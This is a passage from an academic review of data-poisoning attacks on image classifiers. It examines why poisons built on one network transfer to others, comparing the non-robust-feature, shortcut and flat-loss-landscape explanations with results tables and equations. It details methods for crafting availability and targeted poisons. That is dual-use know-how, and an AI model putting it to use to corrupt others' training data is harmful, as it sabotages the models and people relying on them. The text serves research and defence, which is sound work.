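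Gradient matching doesn't depend on a collision. When Geiping and colleagues examined a victim trained on their poisons, the poisons' features were spread out like those of clean images rather than clustered around the target. A filter that discarded the most unusual 10% of images caught 248 of 2,000 poisons, whereas random removal would have caught 200. A poison can therefore transfer to a newly trained network without lying near the target in that network's feature space.

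## The view that models share non-robust features

Two networks can arrange images differently in feature space and still respond to the same patterns in the images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) uses such shared patterns to explain why evasion attacks transfer. The paper argues that ordinary photographs contain faint patterns that people can't see but that predict the label well. Training leads a network to use anything that helps it predict, so networks trained on similar data tend to learn many of the same patterns. An attacker who alters those patterns to fool one network therefore fools others too. Shared patterns would also explain why separately trained models have similar gradients.

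### What counts as a non-robust feature

Ilyas and colleagues give their definition for a problem with two classes, where the label $y$ is +1 or −1. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. It is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst change $\delta$ that the attacker may make:

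$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0 .$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition with $\rho$ well above zero, but the worst allowed change to the input destroys or reverses the feature's correlation with the label.

Suppose images have 1,000 pixels, with brightness measured from mid-gray on a scale whose full range is 1. Each pixel is 0.02 brighter than gray in dog pictures and 0.02 darker in cat pictures, plus independent noise of about 0.1. Nobody could see the difference, but the noise in the average of all the pixels is only about 0.003, so the average predicts the label almost perfectly. An attacker with a perturbation bound of 8/255 can darken every pixel of a dog picture by 0.031. The average falls from 0.02 to −0.011, and a network that relies on it now classifies the picture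 as a cat. If the attacker shifts every image toward the other class in this way, the feature's correlation with the label goes from 0.99 to about −0.56.

### Learning from images that look mislabeled

To show that real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on clean data and chose a new class for each training image. They altered each image slightly until the network assigned it to the new class, then labeled it as that class. A person would see, for example, a normal picture of a dog labeled "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labeled ones.

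| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered toward a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered toward a fixed partner class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strongest evidence. If every dog picture is labeled "cat", a network that learns from the visible content will classify ordinary dogs as cats. The network could reach 43.7% accuracy on ten classes only by learning from the perturbations.

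Robust features could also help explain the random version's result. In *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), Goh showed that a small perturbation can carry faint traces of robust features, which account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in one such experiment. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied that they designed the fixed-partner version to rule this out, because its robust features all point to the wrong label. Eric Wallace suggested that the new network might be copying the old one through its labels. Engstrom and colleagues answered that it can't be copying weights, since the experiment also works across architectures, and that copying features is what they claim happens.

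Ilyas and colleagues also connected these features to transfer. They trained five architectures on fixed-partner images built with a ResNet-50. The more accurately an architecture classified ordinary images after this training, the more often adversarial examples built on the ResNet-50 fooled normally trained networks of that architecture. The sample is small, with five architectures and one surrogate. The correlation also doesn't distinguish shared features from aligned gradients, since an architecture that learns the ResNet-50's features well probably has similar gradients.

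### Why this is already a poisoning result

Ilyas and colleagues set out to explain evasion, but the perturbations in their experiment take effect during training. An attacker builds them on one network, and they determine what a different network learns from scratch. Nakkiran (2019) pointed out in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that the experiment therefore implies a clean-label poisoning attack.

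The argument relies on the fact that a learning algorithm works the same way whatever the classes are called. Suppose the classes are numbered, and each image of class $Y$ is altered toward class $Y+1$. A network trained on these images with the label $Y+1$ gives ordinary images of class $Y$ their correct label 43.7% of the time. If one is then subtracted from every training label, the altered images have their original, correct labels again, and the network's predictions also shift down by one. It therefore gives 43.7% of ordinary images the label $Y-1$ instead of their correct label $Y$, calling cats birds and dogs deer, although every training image looks normal and has the right label.

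Two years later, *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* turned this into a practical availability attack. The attacker trains a surrogate on clean data, freezes it, and alters every training image to fool it, keeping the original labels. This avoids the two-level poisoning problem altogether, since the attacker never has to predict how the victim's training will go. In the untargeted version, the attacker only raises the surrogate's loss on the correct label. In the class-targeted version, the attacker pushes all the images of one class toward the same wrong class, with a different wrong class for each. With a ResNet-18 surrogate, new victims reached these accuracies on clean CIFAR-10 images:

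| Victim | No poison | Untargeted, bound 4 | Class-targeted, bound 4 | Untargeted, bound 8 | Class-targeted, bound 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.6% | 40.1% | 23.8% | 6.3% | 7.3% |
| VGG19 | 92.2% | 53.0% | 28.5% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 94.7% | 41.1% | 23.1% | 7.0% | 7.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | 94.9% | 42.9% | 20.9% | 7.2% | 6.2% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 92.3% | 34.0% | 20.5% | 6.1% | 7.2% |

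Most victims in the last two columns were right less than 10% of the time, which is the accuracy of a network that has learned nothing, so they had learned something systematically wrong. A victim trained on dog pictures altered toward "cat" classified ordinary cats as dogs, because it had learned cat patterns from the perturbations and associated them with the label "dog". The victims fitted the poisoned images almost perfectly but did as badly on the clean originals of those images as on new images.

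When the attacker's wrong classes replaced the original labels, accuracy recovered to between 74% and 79% on all five architectures. One network learned to recognize ordinary cats although its training set contained only pictures of other animals and objects, some of them altered toward "cat". The labels alone can't explain the recovery, because networks trained on pictures of house numbers labeled by the same surrogate reached only 30% to 41% on CIFAR-10.

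Class-targeting matters most when there are many classes. On ImageNet, which has 1,000, untargeted poisons with a bound of 8 reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy from 66.6% to 36.6%, while class-targeted poisons reduced it to 1.5%. This is probably because untargeted attacks push many classes toward the same few. The victim learns to use ostrich patterns if only hens have them, because they then identify hens, but it can ignore them if trucks and dogs have them too, because they don't help to tell those classes apart. On CIFAR-10 with a bound of 8, untargeted poisons already push most victims below chance, which leaves little room for improvement.

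Using a surrogate with the victim's architecture did not always produce the strongest poisons. The accuracy of VGG19 victims fell to 20.9% with poisons built on a VGG19, 15.4% with poisons from a small convolutional network, and 11.0% with poisons from a ResNet-18. Shared features could explain this if attackers can exploit the common patterns better through some networks than others, but that difference would need to be measured separately.

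The attack also depends on altering nearly all the data. When a fifth of the CIFAR-10 images stayed clean, victims reached 88.2% accuracy, about the same as the 87.9% reached by victims trained on the clean images alone. The poisons didn't improve accuracy, but they no longer reduced it, presumably because the victims learned the right labels for the patterns from the clean images. The attack's success is therefore only weak evidence about targeted poisons, which alter far less of the data.

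### Perturbations that don't transfer

Nakkiran replied mainly to show that adversarial examples can also exploit quirks of a single network. Nakkiran altered images so that one ResNet-18 gave them a chosen wrong label while ten others, trained from different random starts, still gave the correct one. With a bound of 8, these perturbations fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time but a new ResNet-18 only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for standard perturbations.

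Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-partner experiment with both kinds of perturbation. In the table below, a network "follows the perturbation" if it gives an ordinary image its true label, and "follows the visible content" if it gives the image the shifted label that such images had in training.

| Perturbation | Transfers to a new network | Follows the perturbation | Follows the visible content |
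|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, per-pixel bound | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, per-pixel bound | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, straight-line bound | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, straight-line bound | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new network learned almost nothing about the imitated classes from the perturbations that didn't transfer. This refutes the claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features, but Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never meant to claim this. The result strengthens the view as an explanation of transfer. Engstrom and colleagues also note that Nakkiran's perturbations fit the trend they had found across architectures, in which poor learning goes with poor transfer.

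By the renaming argument, the same table also serves as a test of poisons. With the original labels restored, a network that follows the visible content is correct, so the last column gives a victim's accuracy on clean images. Under the per-pixel bound, standard perturbations would leave that accuracy at 40.4%, and Nakkiran's would leave it at 75.9%. The standard perturbations, which transfer in evasion, are therefore much stronger poisons. But even 75.9% is well below the roughly 94% that a ResNet-18 normally reaches, so perturbations may also do some harm unrelated to shared features.

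Other parts of the reply are more damaging. Engstrom and colleagues say that networks trained on their fixed-partner images relied more on the faint patterns than on the visible content, but in Nakkiran's experiments this was true under only one of the two bounds. All of Nakkiran's networks were also ResNet-18s trained on the same dataset, so the ten extra networks could have removed either a pattern in the data or a quirk common to ResNet-18s. The cross-architecture results support the first explanation, though only for the architectures that Ilyas and colleagues tried.

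Nakkiran also considers the formal definition empty, because for any robust feature it is possible to construct a non-robust feature that agrees with it on all the data. Every dataset then has non-robust features, whether or not anything in it is fragile. To show that a network can be fragile even when its data is not, Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on all-black and all-white images, with some pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear rule separates the two classes even if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9, but changes of 0.01 fooled the trained network on almost every image, because its decision boundary had curved to fit the wrong labels. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their definition admits features they did not intend, and rely on their experiments to rule those out.

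### What the view predicts for poisons

If poisons transfer through shared non-robust features, they should do the most harm to architectures that learn the surrogate's features well and almost none to architectures that can't learn them. Poisons built on an adversarially trained surrogate, which avoids such features, should also be weak, and they were. A direct test of the first prediction would measure, for each architecture, how well it learns from relabeled images, how often evasion attacks transfer to it, and how much the poisons harm it.

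The closest recent test comes from Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, who designed it for another purpose. They built adversarial poisons on a ResNet-18 and trained very different victims on them:

| Victim | Accuracy without poison | Accuracy with poison |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.5% | 11.2% |
| ViT-B, a vision transformer | 90.9% | 24.2% |
| LeNet-5, a small convolutional network | 80.7% | 31.4% |
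| Three-layer fully connected network | 62.1% | 61.0% |
| Two-layer fully connected network | 56.2% | 55.8% |

The pattern fits the prediction if fully connected networks don't learn the features that a ResNet-18 uses. But nobody measured whether they do, and synthetic noise made without any surrogate had just as little effect on the two networks. They weren't immune to poison in general, since another poison reduced the three-layer network's accuracy to 14.2%. Zhu, Miao and colleagues explain all these results by a fall in mutual information, a measure of how much a network's features for a clean image reveal about its features for the poisoned version. Across ten kinds of altered data, larger falls tended to accompany larger losses of accuracy (rank correlation 0.78). This describes what happens inside a poisoned network, but doesn't explain why a poison built on one network causes it in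 another.

How widely models share these features may also depend on how they learn. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) extracted non-robust features from a network trained with labels and used them to train networks by several methods. On TinyImageNet, networks trained with labels reached 65% of their accuracy with natural images. Contrastive learning, which trains a network without labels to recognize altered copies of the same image, reached 7%, and a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise, reached 14%. With robust features, all three reached at least 77%. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between the methods. Li and colleagues didn't test poisons, but their results suggest that a poison built on a network trained with labels could fail on a victim trained without them.

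Others doubt that the features models share are invisible to people. Ma, Farahmand and colleagues, in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment*, hold that networks agree mostly on features that people can also recognize, while their invisible features differ from model to model. They briefly trained a surrogate to imitate another network's predictions, and its evasion attacks transferred better and contained more of the coarse, low-frequency patterns that they associate with visible content. The training also made the surrogate's loss smoother, which could have improved transfer by itself. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, instead attribute adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and small changes to one disturb others. Changing the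 amount of superposition changed robustness in their toy models, but for a ResNet-18 they showed only that training for robustness changes superposition, not the reverse.

Poisons can transfer to deep victims even if the surrogate has no deep features for them to share. In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) built poisons using only a linear classifier, which has no hidden layers and reaches only about 39% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They subtracted from each image a faint pattern that the classifier associates with the image's own class. Five deep architectures trained on the poisoned images reached between 12.8% and 20.3% accuracy on clean images. The victims may share the faint, natural patterns that even a linear classifier can find, or they may have learned the perturbations only because these were the easiest way to tell the classes apart.

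## The view that poisons teach simple shortcuts

If victim models learned the perturbations in Liu and colleagues' linear-classifier poisons only because they were easy to learn, then a poison needs only a shortcut, a pattern that correlates with the label and is easier to learn than the content of the images. It doesn't have to contain any feature that the surrogate and victim share. The victim learns the pattern instead of the content, so it fails on clean test images, which lack the pattern. Such a poison should transfer to any architecture that learns easy patterns first.

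The evidence comes almost entirely from availability poisons that cover a whole dataset. Researchers call these unlearnable examples, and most propose them as protection for people whose photographs companies scrape without permission, in which case the "attacker" is the owner of the data.

### Error-minimizing noise

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, make every training image as easy as possible. They look for noise $\delta_i$ and surrogate weights $\theta$ that together minimize the training loss:

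$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \min_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\; \ell(x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i;\,\theta).$$

The attacker starts with a surrogate that has random weights and trains it for a few steps on the images with their current noise. The attacker then holds the surrogate fixed and changes each image in several small steps, trimming the noise to the bound after each one. These two stages alternate until the surrogate classifies nearly all the noisy images correctly. Each change to an image goes against the input gradient to lower the loss on the correct label, whereas an evasion attack goes along the gradient to raise it.

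This objective doesn't include clean images, so the harm must be a side effect. With the usual loss, a training image pushes up the score of its correct class in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the network already assigns to that class. At $p=0.5$ this factor is 0.5. If the noise alone raises $p$ to 0.99, the factor falls to 0.01, and the image's content has almost no further influence on the weights. Huang, Ma and colleagues describe this as leading the model to believe that there is nothing to learn. But a new victim starts from random weights, and the noise doesn't lower its loss until it has learned to associate the noise with the class. The explanation therefore works only if networks learn the noise more readily than the content.

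The noise can differ for every image, or all images of a class can share one pattern. With a ResNet-18 surrogate and a bound of 8, both reduced the accuracy of four architectures on CIFAR-10 to between 13% and 29%. Even random noise worked when all images of a class shared it, but only after about 15 passes through the data, so stopping the victim's training early avoided the damage. Random noise that differed from image to image did no harm. A shared pattern is an obvious shortcut because it identifies the class. Huang, Ma and colleagues thought that noise made separately for each image was not explicitly connected to the label, and that it worked because easy images contribute little to training.

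### The separability test

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, found a simple connection between perturbations and labels even when each image has its own perturbation. They subtracted each clean CIFAR-10 image from its poisoned version, gave the remaining perturbation the image's label, and trained a linear classifier on the perturbations alone. The classifier fitted 100% of the perturbations from error-minimizing poisons, two other availability attacks and class-targeted adversarial poisons. It fitted 91.5% of those from untargeted adversarial poisons, but only 49.9% of the clean images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, far too many images for a linear classifier to fit by chance.

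The perturbations stayed just as separable when Yu and colleagues gave the surrogate a smooth activation function, so the result doesn't depend on the surrogate's activation function. They tested this because most image networks use an activation function that makes them piecewise linear, which might have produced linear patterns.

Victim models train on perturbed images, never on the perturbations alone, so the test alone doesn't show that the pattern is still easy to learn once it is added to a photograph. Two theorems in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) imply that a linear network can fit the poisoned images themselves. The best linear fit to clean images was 47% on CIFAR-10 and 32% on CIFAR-100, and the paper uses this difference between poisoned and clean images to detect poisoned datasets.

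Yu and colleagues then reversed the procedure and made separable noise without a surrogate. They assigned each class a corner of a many-dimensional cube and drew random points around that corner, one for each image. They turned each coordinate of a point into a square patch eight pixels wide, scaled the pattern down, and added it to the image. This took less than three seconds for CIFAR-10, compared with about an hour for error-minimizing noise. The table gives accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, using Huang, Ma and colleagues' results for the error-minimizing noise.

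| Victim | No poison | Error-minimizing, one pattern per image | Error-minimizing, one pattern per class | Synthetic separable noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 91.3% | 29.0% | 16.9% | 28.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 94.7% | 19.9% | 16.4% | 13.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.8% | 18.9% | 13.5% | 14.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 95.0% | 20.3% | 14.7% | 10.6% |

This is the best evidence for the shortcut view. The synthetic noise is made without a surrogate, so there are no surrogate gradients, complexity or feature space for the victim to share. It also contains no natural pattern that could serve as a non-robust feature. Yet it harms four architectures about as much as optimized noise does, so an availability poison can work across architectures without any similarity between surrogate and victim.

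One experiment by Yu and colleagues contradicts their conclusion that linear separability is sufficient for a successful attack. A shortcut must also remain easy to learn after the victim transforms its images. When they left out the patches and gave every pixel its own coordinate, the noise was still separable, but victims that trained with random crops and flips kept high accuracy. A crop shifts the image by a few pixels, which disrupts a pattern that depends on exact positions but leaves large patches mostly in place. The colors matter too. When Liu and colleagues added grayscale conversion to the training recipe, accuracy rose from 24% to 83% with synthetic noise and from 25% to 89% with error-minimizing noise.

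Liu and colleagues also tested directly whether victims predict labels from the noise. They added perturbations from the training set to randomly chosen clean test images and measured how often the victim predicted the perturbation's label. Victims of their own linear-classifier poison did so 96% of the time, and victims of a kernel-based attack 88%. The exception was a version of error-minimizing noise designed to withstand adversarial training, whose victims predicted the perturbation's label only 18% of the time, although they did just as badly on clean images. These victims must have learned something more complicated than a fixed pattern for each class, which depends on both the noise and the image underneath.

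If separability makes noise effective, noise should also transfer between datasets as long as it stays separable. *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* (2022) reports that noise interpolated from CIFAR-10 noise remains separable and harmful on CIFAR-100. It reports the same for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, even though SVHN's classes differ in size. However, its evidence for separability comes from two-dimensional plots, which can distort the distances between high-dimensional patterns.

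### Noise that no linear classifier can read

The noise in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022) is the clearest counterexample to the linear version of the view. An autoregressive process computes each pixel from its neighbors by a fixed rule. If each class has its own rule and the starting pixels are random, the noise follows the same rule in every image of a class but looks different in each. Like Yu and colleagues' noise, it can be made without a surrogate or training data.

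A row of four pixels shows why a linear classifier can fail on such noise. Suppose that each pixel equals the one before it in class A, and is the negative of the one before it in class B. Class A has (1, 1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, −1, −1), and class B has (1, −1, 1, −1) and (−1, 1, −1, 1). A linear classifier gives each pixel a fixed weight, so if one pattern in a class raises the score by 3, the other lowers it by 3. Both classes therefore have the same average score, and no threshold can separate them. But a convolutional filter that subtracts each pixel from the next gives 0 everywhere in class A, and 2 or −2 in class B.

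*What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023) repeated the separability test on real autoregressive noise. A linear classifier fitted only 39.6% of the perturbations, compared with 53.9% of clean images. Yet in He and colleagues' experiments, the noise reduced a ResNet-18 to 11.8% accuracy and a ResNet-50 to 10.1%, so a poison does not have to be linearly separable to work.

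Removing the linear patterns is a stronger test because it shows which poisons depend on them. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues train a linear classifier on the poisoned images, which gives one direction in pixel space for each of the ten classes, and then subtract each image's components along those directions. Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied this defense to several poisons in *FUSE*. Victims recovered to 88% accuracy with synthetic separable noise, close to the 90% they reach when the defense is applied to clean data. They recovered to 65% with error-minimizing noise and stayed at 13% with autoregressive noise. So linear directions account for nearly all of the harm from synthetic noise and none of the harm from autoregressive noise. They account for only part of the harm from error-minimizing noise, even though it passes the separability test perfectly.

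The shortcut view can still be defended in a weaker form, which requires only that the pattern be easy for the victim model to learn. Autoregressive noise is easy for a convolutional network to learn, and *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* shows that a classifier with hand-set parameters can separate the classes. But this version of the view predicts less, because without a way to measure in advance how easily a given architecture will learn a pattern, any poison that works could be called easy after the fact.

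### What victims learn besides the shortcut

A victim model with low accuracy on clean images may still have learned useful features that its last layer ignores. To test this, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues saved a ResNet-18 after every pass through poisoned data. They froze each saved feature extractor, trained a new last layer on 5,000 clean images, and reported the best result.

| What the feature extractor was trained on | Accuracy with a new last layer |
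|---|---|
| Nothing (random weights) | 36.0% |
| Error-minimizing noise, one pattern per class | 34.1% |
| Error-minimizing noise, one pattern per image | 39.6% |
| Synthetic separable noise | 43.3% |
| Autoregressive noise | 58.7% |
| Random noise, one pattern per class | 66.8% |
| Adversarial poisons | 70.0% |

Error-minimizing noise fits the shortcut view best, since models trained on it learned hardly anything useful beyond what random weights provide. The adversarial poisons fit it worst, because their victims' features kept improving throughout training, as one would expect if the perturbations contain real features of other classes. Those poisons are linearly separable too, so one can't tell from separability which of the two explanations applies to a given poison.

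A shortcut can also come to dominate after the network has learned some useful features, contrary to what the view suggests. With random noise and autoregressive noise, the victims' accuracy on clean images rose in the first passes through the data and then fell to chance, and the useful features were present only early in training.

### Victims with other architectures

Liu and colleagues' perturbations are the most direct application of the view, because their surrogate is a classifier that can learn only linear patterns. They choose each perturbation to carry the pattern of its image's class and to hide the image's content, so that the classifier can't tell the classes apart once they subtract the perturbations from the images. Generating the perturbations takes 41 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with about 11 hours for adversarial poisons. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the poison reduced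 the accuracy of five deep architectures to between 1.4% and 3.1%, where random guessing would give 1%.

They propose that such poisons make deep networks behave more like linear ones, which would limit what the networks can learn. Their evidence is that poisoned networks are more vulnerable to a one-step evasion attack, which works best on nearly linear models. With 90% of the data poisoned, a change of 1 per pixel lowered the network's accuracy by 55 percentage points, compared with 20 points for a network trained only on the clean part. All eight poisons they tested increased this vulnerability. But a network that predicts labels from faint patterns has to be sensitive to faint changes, whether or not it is linear. Autoregressive noise produced one of the largest effects in their comparison, although no linear classifier can use it to predict labels, so the test probably measures sensitivity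 more than linearity.

Cai and colleagues tested a wider range of victims. They found that much of the effect of existing noise depends on fine detail, since blurring training images that contained synthetic noise raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 14% to 54%. Their method trains a noise generator while removing a random band of spatial frequencies at each step, so that no single band contains the whole pattern. They built the noise on a ResNet-18 and tested it on victims including ConvNeXt (a modern convolutional network), MLP-Mixer (which has neither convolutions nor attention in the usual sense) and Swin-T (a transformer).

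| Victim | Error-minimizing noise | *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* | Cai and colleagues' noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 17.9% | 13.4% | 11.4% |
| VGG-11 | 29.3% | 26.3% | 11.7% |
| Vision transformer | 24.4% | 26.3% | 10.9% |
| ConvNeXt | 15.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% |
| MLP-Mixer | 11.7% | 16.5% | 10.1% |
| Swin-T | 24.2% | 49.8% | 15.5% |

Cai and colleagues don't report the last three architectures' accuracy without poison, so how much accuracy those models lost is unknown, but all accuracies under the new noise are close to the 10% expected from random guessing. The older noise also doesn't weaken steadily as victims become less like the surrogate. Error-minimizing noise left MLP-Mixer with much lower accuracy than VGG-11, even though VGG-11 is a convolutional network like the surrogate.

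By contrast, *DiffUE* (Meerza, Ozturk and colleagues, 2026) reports that unlearnable examples lose effect as the victim's architecture diverges from the ResNet-18 surrogate's. Its method hides noise in an image's high-level attributes, such as lighting and tone. According to the paper, the poisons work better on a ResNet-50 than on a VGG-16 because the ResNet-50 represents images more like the surrogate does. However, the paper's ResNet-18 figures in this comparison are identical to those it gives for victims that used adversarial training, so the pattern may not hold for ordinary training.

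Differences in how quickly networks learn shortcuts could also explain a gap between ResNets and VGG networks. Yu and colleagues' synthetic noise, made without a surrogate, left VGG-11 with 28% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the other three architectures with 11% to 15%. VGG-11 was also the least affected on SVHN and CIFAR-100, though not on the ImageNet subset. Dissimilarity to a surrogate can't explain these results, but VGG-11 may learn this kind of shortcut more slowly. In experiments that use only ResNet surrogates, this would look like poor transfer.

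### Pretrained victims

All these victims started from random weights, which makes the content of an image hard to learn. A pretrained network already has features for the content, so the noise may no longer be easier to learn. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained all the layers of ResNet-18s on poisoned CIFAR-10 images, starting from either random weights or weights trained on ImageNet.

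| Training data | From random weights | From ImageNet weights |
|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing noise | 16.4% | 61.8% |
| Synthetic separable noise | 13.5% | 54.2% |
| *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* | 10.7% | 82.7% |

Without poison, the pretrained network reached 84.1%, so the noise in the last row had almost no effect on it. The pretrained weights seem to be the cause, because both columns use the same architecture and accuracy on clean images fell steadily as Li, Xu and colleagues replaced the pretrained layers with random ones a few at a time.

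The surrogates' lack of pretraining explains little of the poisons' failure. When Li, Xu and colleagues rebuilt the error-minimizing noise on a surrogate with the same ImageNet weights as the victim, accuracy fell only from 61.8% to 59.8%. The poisons' effect depended little on how closely the surrogate resembled the victim and much more on the strength of the competing content, as the shortcut view predicts.

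Li, Xu and colleagues therefore designed noise to override the image content. They train a pretrained surrogate for a step on correctly labeled, noisy images. Then they add one class's noise to images of another class and adjust it until the surrogate predicts the noise's class. With this poison, the pretrained ResNet-18 reached only 14.4% accuracy. So a shortcut can still mislead a pretrained victim, but the attacker has to make it stronger than the features the victim already has.

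Freezing some of the pretrained layers shows where in the network the victim learns the noise. In *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) divided a ResNet-18 into four blocks and froze different pairs at their pretrained values. With autoregressive noise, accuracy was 79% when the first two blocks were frozen and 12% when the last two were. With error-minimizing noise, the difference was smaller, 65% against 43%. Wang and colleagues suggest that early layers trained on natural images filter out patterns that don't resemble such images. This fits the structure of autoregressive noise, since the victim has to learn the relation between neighboring pixels in its early layers.

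The protection may be even stronger for large pretrained models. Cai and colleagues took CLIP, which was pretrained on pairs of images and captions, and fine-tuned only the last part of its image network on poisoned CIFAR-10 images. Five earlier kinds of noise lowered its accuracy from 90.5% by less than one percentage point, and Cai and colleagues' own noise lowered it by 4.3 points.

### When some of the data stay clean

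Synthetic separable noise reduced a ResNet-18 to 13.5% accuracy when it covered all of CIFAR-10. When it covered 80%, accuracy was 86.3%. Yu and colleagues compared such victims with networks trained on the clean images alone:

| Share of data poisoned | Clean part alone | With synthetic noise | With error-minimizing noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82.6% | 85.7% | 85.2% |
| 80% | 86.5% | 86.3% | 86.8% |
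| 50% | 92.4% | 92.9% | 92.8% |

The victim model gains little from the poisoned images but still learns from the clean ones. The noise can't lower the loss on clean training images, so the model also has to learn their content, which resembles that of clean test images.

Liu and colleagues explain this with parameter gradients. Let $\alpha$ be the poisoned share, and let $L_c$ and $L_u$ be the average losses on the clean and poisoned images. To first order, one training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the clean loss by

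$$-\eta\,\nabla L_c^\top\big[(1-\alpha)\nabla L_c + \alpha\nabla L_u\big] = -\eta\,(1-\alpha)\,\lVert\nabla L_c\rVert^2,$$

provided that the two gradients are perpendicular, as they nearly were in their experiments. At 80% poison, each step lowers the clean loss by a fifth as much as it would on clean data. Training goes more slowly but in the same direction, and a normal training run is long enough to make up much of the difference. At 100% poison, the clean loss stops falling altogether.

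The effect of poisoning on a class depends on whether that class has clean examples, not on how much of the whole dataset is poisoned. When Yu and colleagues poisoned every image of one CIFAR-10 class, only 10% of the data, accuracy was 2.7% on that class and 94.7% on the others. They also poisoned all the photographs of 50 people in a face dataset of 10,575 people. The network recognized those 50 people 13.6% of the time and the others more than 80%.

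A poison that loses its effect when mixed with clean data may still transfer between models. Adversarial poisons built on a ResNet-18 lose their effect even on new ResNet-18s when a fifth of the data is clean. In He and colleagues' tests, the same happened with ResNet-50s, whose accuracy recovered from 12.8% to 90.1%. These experiments therefore show a limit on the attack's strength that comparing architectures at full poisoning would not.

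The limit doesn't apply to every availability poison. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, move images toward other classes to raise the Bayes error, which is the error rate of the best possible classifier. Their poison conflicts with the clean images instead of offering an easier alternative. When half of CIFAR-10 was clean, training on that half alone gave 91.2% accuracy. Adding the other half, poisoned with an existing kind of noise, raised accuracy to 92.5%, while poisoning it with their method lowered accuracy to 69.7%.

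The shortcut view therefore explains targeted poisons poorly. An attacker with a 1% budget alters 500 CIFAR-10 images and leaves at least 4,500 clean ones in every class, far more than a victim needs to learn the content. Gradient matching often succeeds against newly trained networks at that budget. Its poisons have to change the prediction on one target while the victim learns everything else normally. A pattern that only makes the poisoned images easy to classify would not cause the victim to mislabel a target that lacks the pattern.

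## The view that lasting poisons need flat loss landscapes

A targeted poison works only if the victim's training ends at weights that give the target the attacker's label, and every new training run ends at different weights. He et al. argue that a poison still works after retraining if the attacker's loss is low both at the surrogate's final weights and at the weights around them. Their attack based on this idea outperforms ordinary gradient matching. But the improvement is small compared with the drop in success when the victim's architecture differs from the surrogate's, and the argument doesn't explain why the attack outperforms gradient matching in that case.

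### Many weights fit the same data

Many settings of a deep network's weights usually fit the poisoned data equally well. Suppose a model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and its training loss is $a^2(1+b^2)$. The loss is zero whenever $a=0$, whatever the value of $b$. If $a$ starts close to zero, training moves it to zero and hardly changes $b$.

Now suppose the attacker's loss is $(b-3)^2$. A surrogate that starts near $b=3$ stays there, so the attack looks perfect. A victim that starts near $b=-1$ also stays where it is and fits the training data just as well, but the attacker's loss is about 16.

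*On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (2022) shows how reusing a model's weights can mislead someone who designs training data. One experiment designed a single artificial example, with a label spread over several digits, to teach a linear classifier to recognize handwritten digits. When the classifier restarted from scratch after each change to the example, the label settled on a mixture of three digits. When the classifier kept its weights, the label kept changing, and the classifier learned all ten digits over time. Data designed the second way worked poorly on newly initialized models, which see only the final version. A poisoner who keeps training one surrogate while adjusting the poison therefore risks producing poison that works poorly on a newly initialized victim.

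### The sharpness-aware objective

He and colleagues start from the set of all models that a victim might plausibly end up with, meaning those whose training loss on the poisoned data is below some threshold $\tau$. The attacker prepares for the member of this set on which the attack works worst:

$$\min_{X_p}\; \max_{\theta\in\Theta(X_p)} L_{\text{adv}}(\theta), \qquad \Theta(X_p) = \{\theta : L_{\text{train}}(X_c\cup X_p;\theta)\le\tau\}.$$

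If the attack succeeds on the worst member, it succeeds on all of them. Nobody can search the whole set for a deep network, however, so He and colleagues search only the immediate surroundings of one trained surrogate, $\theta^*$:

$$\min_{X_p}\; \max_{\lVert v\rVert\le\rho} L_{\text{adv}}\big(\theta^*(X_p)+v\big), \qquad \rho = 0.05 .$$

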